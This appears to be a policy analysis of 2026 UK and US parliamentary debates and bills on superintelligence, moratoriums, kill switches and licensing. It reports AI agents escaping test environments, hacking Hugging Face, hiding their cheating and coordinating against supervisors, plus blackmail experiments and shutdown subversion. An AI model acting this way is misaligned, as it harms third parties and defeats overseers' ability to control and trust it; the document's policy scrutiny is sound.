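| Lloyd (minister) | AI that evades human control | AI Security Institute | A competitive country is a safer one | Testing, research and investment |

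### Whom the speakers believed

Peers cited company executives far more than they cited anyone else. The counts below cover the 22 speeches by peers other than ministers, and one speech can appear in several rows.

| Source | 8 January (12 speeches) | 29 January (10 speeches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and senior executives of AI companies | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| MI5's director general | 4 | 0 | 4 |
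| Open letters and calls other than the 2023 extinction statement | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2023 extinction statement | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Experiments in which a model tried blackmail | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic's report of a largely AI-run cyber attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Philosophy, theology, poetry or film | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Security Institute's findings or staff | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | 1 | 1 | 2 |
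| Surveys of AI researchers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A named technical paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No speaker quoted scripture, and the bishop relied on Aquinas. More than half the speeches mentioned the AI Security Institute, but mostly to praise it or to call for strengthening it. Ten of the 22 speeches cited Anthropic's executives, experiments or reports, so much of the apparent broad agreement drew on material from one company.

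The argument from authority is that the people who know AI best say it could end in catastrophe, and they probably mean it, because they would lose money if governments believed them and stopped them. Governments should therefore believe them and act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, put it most briefly when she said that the executives were worried, so she was too, and "we all should be worried".

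This is a reasonable basis for taking the danger seriously, because few peers can assess a model themselves and people seldom exaggerate the faults of their own products. But a company can also attract investors by describing its product as almost unimaginably powerful, and Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, complained of "a great deal of hype" about AGI. An executive also knows much more about what a model can do next year than about the probability of human extinction, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

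Experts also disagree, but Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, was the only speaker on 29 January to say so in any detail. He placed Hinton at one end of the range of opinion, expecting superintelligence soon, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun at the other, with Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind between them. LeCun had given evidence to Parliament's all-party group on AI three days earlier, according to the law firm CMS (2026), which advises the group. Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the group, cited Bengio and Russell in his speech but not LeCun.

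The authorities a speaker cites may be right about the danger and still not support the speaker's remedy. Hunt and Foster both cited Hassabis as willing to pause, but he had said he would do so if every other company and country did. His statement helps the case for an international agreement, because it suggests a company might accept one, but it doesn't show that any company or country would pause before the others.

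The peers cited little research, although one outside commentator, lovkush (2026), wrote in *A pause on superintelligent AI?* that "they have done their background reading". The only technical paper anyone named was by Google DeepMind, and Tarassenko took from it his definition of superintelligence as the top of five levels of ability. The Lords Library's briefing for 8 January had summarised the blackmail study, an AI Security Institute report on trends and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. It also covered a government-commissioned study by the research organisation RAND on how to detect and contain an AI that escapes control. None of the speakers that day named any of these, though Goldsmith described the blackmail experiment. Nor did anyone repeat the briefing's statement that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. Four-minute speeches left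 little room to review the literature, but peers could have cited studies in the time they spent citing chief executives.

### Is a small chance intolerable?

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, argued from probability as well as authority. He said most researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and that reviews of expert opinion suggested 5 to 20 per cent. "Even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry," he said, and concluded that a moratorium with binding rules was "our only hope".

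The risk would be alarming even if Strasburger's estimates were ten times too high. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

The comparison with aviation is less exact. Airlines operate tens of thousands of flights a day, so a 1 per cent chance of a crash on each would mean hundreds of crashes daily. Superintelligence would arrive once, and estimates of its danger, like the one in Fairfax's aeroplane comparison of 2023, are not based on past cases. But the aviation industry became safe by investigating its crashes, which would be impossible after human extinction.

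Strasburger's argument has a bigger gap between the risk and the remedy. To justify a moratorium, he needed to show how much of the danger it would remove and what new dangers it would create. He admitted that a moratorium would be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. Lord Markham, a Conservative, hardly disagreed with him about the size of the risk and accepted that "10% or so" was significant. But he opposed a unilateral moratorium because he thought it would make North Korea more likely to develop the technology first.

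### Treaties in bad times

Hunt knew that January 2026 was a poor moment to propose a treaty, but he said countries had reached agreements "in equally turbulent times or worse", citing a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, though he made its adoption sound quicker than it was.

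Hunt's second and better argument was that countries want AI for military advantage, but a country that loses control of its own weapons or infrastructure has gained nothing. Every government therefore has a selfish reason to agree, even with governments it distrusts.

Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but said that while Donald Trump was president the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. This is an objection to the timing, and even if she was right, Britain could have prepared a text and found allies while it waited. She preferred to make companies report what they were doing and submit to audit, which a British government could require without American support.

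Tarassenko's objection did not depend on who was president. After talking with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He gave no reasons, but Markham did. Markham said that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and large sites that other countries can observe, and that North Korea obtained the weapons anyway. Superintelligence, he argued, would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. Nobody on 29 January had proposed a moratorium for the West alone, but an international one might become that if other countries could easily cheat. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, had made a similar point in December, when he said that trusting hostile states to follow AI protocols was "naive at best and dangerous at worst".

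Hunt's examples don't answer this. The nuclear treaty he meant was probably the 1987 one, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could count those missiles, but not superintelligent systems, which don't exist yet and might look much like ordinary ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol also required countries to give up things they could mostly do without, whereas Markham thought superintelligence was a prize the winner would keep.

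Goldsmith had given the best available reply three weeks earlier. He pointed out that the most advanced systems need the newest chips, that makers of those chips depend on a small supply of lithography machines, and that the chips end up in enormous data centres. Inspectors could watch all three. This makes it hard to believe that al-Qaeda could build a superintelligence, at least while the leading companies still need such data centres. It is less reassuring about a large state that makes its own chips, or about a later time when better methods need fewer chips.

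Goldsmith did not speak on 29 January, and nobody repeated his argument. Foster asked for "verifiable commitments" without saying how to verify them. Hunt (2026) returned to the subject during the Delhi AI summit in February, in the article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt added British experience with treaties on landmines and the arms trade, but again said nothing about enforcement.

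### The Warnock precedent

The idea that spread most widely came from Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, who drew on the Warnock inquiry. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed that researchers should not keep human embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep them alive for only about two. The limit has lasted 40 years. Harding complained that the AI Security Institute studies what models do but not what they should do.

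Warnock's example shows that a country can set a limit before the technology reaches it, when fewer people have money or careers at stake. Hunt added that clear rules gave British embryo research a competitive advantage. Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach for AI eight years earlier and that governments had not followed it.

The peers who praised Warnock disagreed about what her example supported. Hunt used it to argue for a moratorium, while Tarassenko wanted a commission instead of one. Warnock's rule let embryo research go ahead for up to 14 days, so it fits regulation better than a ban. The rule also worked because its limit was clear. An inquiry would have to find an equally clear limit for AI, and Camrose said on 8 January that governments, companies and researchers do not agree on what AGI means. The risks also differ, because a foreign laboratory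 that broke the 14-day rule would not harm people in Britain, whereas an escaped superintelligence would. An inquiry could still be worthwhile, since it would give British negotiators something definite to propose.

### Two other ways to see the problem

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked the minister to confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress the development of ASI". He said that people have a natural urge to inquire and discover, and that nobody should suppress the AI revolution. He had also said that he wrote his speech without consulting "any other agency, alive or automatic", which may have been a dig at those who had thanked ControlAI.

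Natural curiosity doesn't justify letting people build anything they like. Warnock's rule also restricts inquiry, and biological research has continued under it. Stevenson was more persuasive about regulators. He doubted that Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, could regulate superintelligence as well. Ofcom works through codes that take a long time to write and that companies can challenge in court. His doubt was awkward for ministers, whose policy was to rely on existing regulators.

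Kidron, a crossbencher, said that AI becomes unsafe when companies develop it for profit without accountability, and when a state builds it into services that the state "can neither inspect nor exit". Her example was a new £240 million contract between the Ministry of Defence and the American company Palantir. She doubted that clever machines were the problem, and said people would lose control of AI because they had designed systems in which "no one is responsible" and nobody could step in.

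She was describing what the Lords Library calls passive loss of control, and Britain is much closer to that than to a machine takeover. Her remedies, audit and the power to change supplier, would help against both. But she presented her account as a replacement for the takeover account, and gave no reason to think that a well-designed organisation could overcome resistance from a very capable system. British ownership would not help much either if the system's builders did not know how to control it.

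### What ministers said and what they left out

Three ministers answered the five debates: Kanishka Narayan in the Commons, and Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd of Effra in the Lords. They reported that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, was tracking the abilities an AI would need to evade control, and was distributing £15 million for alignment research. On 3 February, Leong said some experts believed that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

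Their main argument was that regulators should control most AI "at the point of use", so that the medicines regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, had defended this approach in December by comparing AI to the wheel, since governments regulate cars rather than wheels. The approach is sensible for a tool whose dangers depend on how it is used. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether it gave "a free pass" to the developers of general systems, and Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. The incident of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, showed the weakness of the approach, because no customer was using the agents and there was therefore no point of use to regulate.

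Ministers repeatedly answered a related question instead of the one they were asked. Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat. Leong answered at length without using the word "extinction", though he offered to write to peers about anything he had missed. When Harding asked for a commission like Warnock's, Lloyd replied that the institute published its findings. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, asked whether Britain might follow California in requiring developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong replied by describing investment in British AI and training in AI skills.

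The clearest case was Lloyd's reply to Hunt on 29 January. Hunt asked whether the government would propose a moratorium on superintelligence, and Lloyd used neither "moratorium" nor "superintelligence" in her reply. She said that for Britain to lead in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal. Her claim is reasonable if the concern is dependence on foreign companies, which worried Kidron, but it fails as an answer to Hunt because a British company can lose control of a system as easily as an American one.

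Ministers were also evasive about Labour's promised law, saying they could not speculate about future legislation. According to the Lords Library, however, the plan had already changed. In March 2025 a minister promised a public consultation "in due course". By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering action in specific areas instead of "a big all-encompassing bill". On 26 January Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when, after 18 months, it had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting, and gave guidance on data protection as her first example.

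## Congress in 2026: from private worry to bills that would ban or license

In March 2026 a Senate subcommittee discussed AI under the title "Less Hype, More Help". By early December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and a fourth that would ban superintelligence. Between March and December, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Much of what legislators said about these events is in letters, press releases and social media posts, so nobody could interrupt them with questions.

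### Two meetings in the spring

The Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness held the 3 March hearing. Its chairman, the North Carolina Republican Ted Budd, warned that China was well placed to spread AI "quickly and broadly". Three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell industrial software, robots or medical AI. According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), they presented AI as a way to relieve labour shortages and save lives.

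Demetri Giannikopoulos of the medical company Rad AI said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. If AI could prevent a tenth of that harm, each year without it would leave 80,000 people dead or disabled, which is a good argument for hurrying. A legislator could support medical AI and still want to pause the training of the most capable general models, because hospitals would keep the scan-reading tools that already exist, though better general models might eventually have improved those tools.

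The mood was quite different on 16 April at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Most of the lawmakers talked about what frightened them, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a republished news report. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, instead compared a panellist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

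Many members mentioned that Anthropic had recently limited its Mythos model to selected customers because the model appeared able to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He began by saying that AI was "not going anywhere", so he had already decided that Congress could not avoid the danger he was asking about.

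Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. That is sensible for someone who thinks extinction unlikely, since research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. But if people understand the models so poorly, Atkinson had less reason to be confident that AI won't kill us.

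John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite fear, that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. This is also a fear of losing control. A system that refuses orders on moral grounds might be safer if a tyrant uses it but more dangerous if a democracy at war does, so members who all want "control" may disagree about what an AI system should do.

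### The summer's incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left a test environment and hacked another organisation.

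On 10 August Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also appear. All 19 signatories were Democrats. They wrote that OpenAI's model had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days, and that Anthropic had missed its own incidents for months. They also warned about mass unemployment.

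In April members had talked about disaster as a question or a forecast. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act, and imagined that "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". After July, members could cite incidents that had already happened. Casar and colleagues wrote that these might be "the canary in the coal mine". In September Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued similarly in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), describing developers' loss of control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as a sign of worse to come. By November Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, was describing such incidents as ongoing. Companies write their own rules, she said, "while their own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,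 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic could tell the House that nobody had seen models behave in the real world as they did in the blackmail experiments. Sceptics could no longer raise that objection after the incidents, because OpenAI's test, though also artificial, had a real company as its victim.

They are weaker evidence for extinction. A canary warns miners because the gas that kills the bird will also kill them, so the comparison works only if the small harm and the large one have the same cause. To some extent they do, because the agents pursued an assignment in a way their makers had not intended and broke into a company's systems because that helped. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for losing control (capability, propensity and opportunity) were therefore all present on a small scale. But the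 agents were looking for answers, and neither Axios nor the August letter reports that they sought lasting power or tried to hurt anyone. Anyone who infers from this that AI could become impossible to stop still needs an argument about how much more capable it will become.

According to the letter, two leading companies were slow to notice that a model had misbehaved, and one took months. This delay may be the most worrying detail, because many sceptics accept that a model might misbehave but expect people to catch it in time.

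On 23 July Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Lieu argued that this was necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Mark Beall, who had testified to the House about the race with China, supported the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*). But a kill switch, like a brake, helps only if someone notices the danger, so it would also need good monitoring and prompt reports. Nobody could have ordered a shutdown of Anthropic's models during the months when nobody knew what they had done.

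Some of the bills that followed the incidents had other origins. On the day Lieu's bill appeared, two other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader plan for overseeing the most advanced models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, notes that the act came from a discussion draft about seven weeks older. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responded to a statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Monitoring would not slow that work, but it would give officials some idea of how far it had gone.

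### The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the August letter, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. They released a summary before the full text, and six days later Sanders was still saying he would introduce the bill "soon". Sanders argued that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control of an extremely dangerous technology, society should not let them make it more advanced. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise goes further than Axios' description of the companies' position, which is that they may not be able to control increasingly powerful models. That possibility is a less urgent problem than a loss of control that is already happening.

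The bill would prohibit three kinds of system:

1. AI that surpasses human intelligence.
2. AI with the capacity to overthrow human governments.
3. AI with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

The first test, "surpasses human intelligence", is a poor legal test unless the law also specifies the tasks and whom the system is compared with, because a chess program surpasses everybody at one task. The second test describes what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The third is the most practical because testers can check whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It might cover a fairly weak model with a bad defect, perhaps including some models already on sale, which would make the ban much wider than its name suggests.

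The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Its length would depend on what officials did, not on whether AI systems were safe. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong it by leaving the agency unfinished, and one who liked them could end it quickly with weak rules. Congress could instead require evidence that developers can control their systems before the pause ends, but then it might never end.

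The usual objection to a pause is that the United States would fall behind in the AI race. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive. Sanders and Casar answer that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence. This is better than ignoring the problem, but American companies would have to stop before any other country had agreed to. The Chinese scientists on Sanders's panel in April wanted cooperation but could not commit their government to it.

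A company that broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology publication, describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Punishing attempts makes sense because no court could punish anyone after human extinction.

But developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. If a finding could destroy the company, its managers would have a strong reason not to look, or not to tell anyone what they found. According to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. The sponsors evidently expect developers to repair some models, so the law would need to distinguish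 clearly between defects that a company must fix and crimes, and it would help to reward companies for reporting early.

The same agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destruction would probably come too late if a system could overthrow a government, so the bill depends on its earlier monitoring.

Sanders's office compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* says the bill would make superintelligence as taboo as enriched uranium. But companies lawfully enrich uranium under licence to fuel power stations, so the example fits a licensing system better than a ban, unless superintelligence is more like a bomb than a fuel. Sanders and Casar think it is, because they don't believe anyone could control it.

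Gizmodo contrasts the bill with the opposite proposal from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who wrote that the way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". Wide distribution would stop one company or government from holding all the power, which a ban enforced by a single agency might not do if somebody cheated. But the proposal depends on people being able to direct the system, which Sanders and Casar deny they can do, and it would also give superintelligence to the few people who want to start a pandemic.

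Axios reported that other critics see talk of doom as a form of hype for the AI industry. That could explain why executives talk about the end of the world, but not why agents hacked Hugging Face. Gizmodo called the bill's passage a long shot under the current administration, "to put it very mildly".

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he no longer thought anyone could develop AI safely. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

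The two researchers had different periods in mind. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance would mean only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure was a minimum, and someone who expects AI to keep improving would put more of the risk in later years. Neither figure comes from a calculation that an outsider could check.

Coxon's resignation was in some ways weaker evidence than the summer's incidents, because it showed what researchers believed rather than what an AI system had done. The concern also wasn't entirely new, since company heads had signed the extinction statement in 2023. But Coxon's sincerity is easier to believe than an executive's because Coxon gave up a job, though a sincere person can still be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

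Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said that people who fear the technology continue to build it because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. If he was right, no company will stop by itself, and one that did would change little, but a law that binds every company could make them all stop. The same problem arises between countries, however, because American law does not bind China.

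Sanders responded the next day that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future, and gave this as the reason for his bill. The researchers had stated a belief about the future, as many of them had done publicly for years, but "admit" suggests a known fact that they had been hiding. Casar called the situation an emergency and again asked for hearings.

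The reaction went well beyond the legislators who usually raised the subject. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joined. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted the Speaker to convene a special session on AI. Moran wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and possible presidential candidate, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously".

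In these posts, members asked for attention rather than for any particular law. The posts show that fear of AI had become respectable in both parties, but a member could have written any of them without deciding whether the danger was extinction, hacking or unemployment. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had run the Senate's 2023 hearings, took the more useful step of writing separately to OpenAI with questions. Hawley wanted details of the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards and had used public websites to coordinate. His question matters because a single badly built test environment might explain one escape but would less easily explain repeated coordination.

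The most surprising name on Rozen's list was Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Six months after his committee's "Less Hype" hearing, Cruz said on the television programme *The View* that he was working on a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune had said in July that he had already spent "quite a while" on it, so Coxon's resignation probably drew public attention to the bill rather than prompting it. A critic quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that Cruz's committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

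Schiff's article of 13 September helps explain why the worry stayed private for so long. He wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, because many of the companies and their workers are in California, but wasn't sure everyone in Congress had. He called himself "far from an expert". He based his case for acting partly on the failure to regulate social media, a comparison senators had made in 2023. He also cited the agents, an example senators had lacked in 2023, and asked for independent monitors inside AI companies.

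In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that the incidents and whistleblowers had made it "clear" that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are reasonable evidence of catastrophic risk, because an agent that can hack one company might be able to hack a hospital. The claim about existential risk depends much more on what the whistleblowers believe. The groups' main request, that the government rather than the companies should set binding safety standards, depends only on the claim about catastrophic risk.

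For a few days a law seemed close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

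### Three bills to oversee or license frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act changed a good deal during the autumn. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced it with four colleagues from both parties. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) called it a "national, risk-based framework". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed companies in higher tiers based on their AI spending over the previous 36 months. Hawley and Blumenthal had chosen the same 10²⁶ threshold in 2025.

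The July version would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explained. ARI objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The complaint about whistleblowers looked stronger after Coxon took his warning to social media in September.

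Trahan's revised bill does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released a discussion draft of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December, and Schiff announced another, the MONITOR Act, a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals on 4 December.

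| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
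| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models, including by refusing a licence | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |
| Liability | Hashim and colleagues report no special rules | Hashim and colleagues report no special rules | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

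The MONITOR Act is closest to the licences that OpenAI's Sam Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach to model releases into law. The FRONTIER Act places the lightest requirements on companies. Without binding standards, the government would have to decide case by case whether a model is dangerous, and a company could fairly complain that it had no rule to follow. But experts still disagree about which tests matter, and if Congress sets a standard too early, companies could have to pass the wrong ones.

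Several of the bills' sponsors cite the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any release, so a licence that applies only at release would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act is better on this point because evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally. But agents could escape from a badly secured evaluation too, whoever runs it. Rules about how to contain a model during testing would have been more relevant to the incidents than rules about its test score.

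The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the incidents well because it is meant for unintended actions against third parties, and Hugging Face was a third party. Making companies pay for small escapes would give them a reason to prevent large ones, but liability would be less effective against a rare disaster that cost more than any company owns.

The act also goes further than the other two bills on recursive self-improvement. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of all the provisions in the three bills, this one responds most directly to Beall's 2025 warning that the risk begins when AI can build its own successors. Someone worried about China should also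 object to it most, because a lead could grow fastest through automated research.

The sponsors mostly avoid that argument. Maloy says companies ought to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, and praises the bill for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Jacobs says no industry "gets to police itself". Neither statement depends on believing that AI could cause extinction, which makes the bill easier for a sceptic to support. But limits on the growth of AI's capabilities are hard to justify without some fear of what very capable systems would do.

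Hashim and colleagues, who plainly want Congress to act, call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Even if the act became law on the first day of the next Congress, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

### What happens when this Congress ends

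The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text but must gather cosponsors again, and the bill gets a new number and restarts in committee. The 11 bills that cleared committee in the summer would lose that progress. The SAFE AI Act would lose less, because its sponsors have so far released only a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a month before the deadline, so it is probably an opening position for 2027.

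According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control Congress from January, which will let them choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. They will still need Republican votes to pass most laws, because ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

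## Westminster from spring to November 2026: a ban bill, a committee report and a change of tone

In January 2026 ministers would not say whether they supported a moratorium on superintelligence. Over the following months, Andy Burnham became prime minister, AI agents escaped from their test environments, and more than 70 parliamentarians backed a bill to make developing superintelligence a crime. At the end of November Burnham told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

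### The kill-switch amendment

In the spring a supporter of ControlAI's campaign proposed adding a "kill switch" to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that ministers could have AI systems shut down in an emergency. Using a government bill made sense because it is much more likely to become law than a private member's bill. But the proposal didn't fit the bill's subject as well. The bill makes organisations in areas such as health, energy and transport prepare for cyber threats, so its duties fall mainly on those an AI system might harm rather than on the system's developer.

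The amendment had not produced a kill switch by November, when a Commons committee listed the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment as a gap in British law. Even with such a power, ministers might close a British data centre but could not stop a training run in Texas, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward the much larger Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The text seems to come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a full published draft with 42 sections, though Sobel's version may differ from it in places.

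The draft counts an AI system as superintelligent, however clever it is, if it could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This is a clearer test than whether a system "surpasses human intelligence", the first test in Bernie Sanders's American bill. But a fairly narrow hacking agent that got past the intelligence services and damaged the power grid would arguably qualify, and few people would call it superintelligent.

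Since officials can't safely test for such abilities, the draft regulates things they can observe earlier, which it calls precursors.

| Precursor | What the home secretary must include | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against material improvement, such as filtering training data |
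| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody intentionally works on it |

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence, or helped others do so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless investigators needed it as evidence. The same penalties would apply to intentional work on automated AI research.

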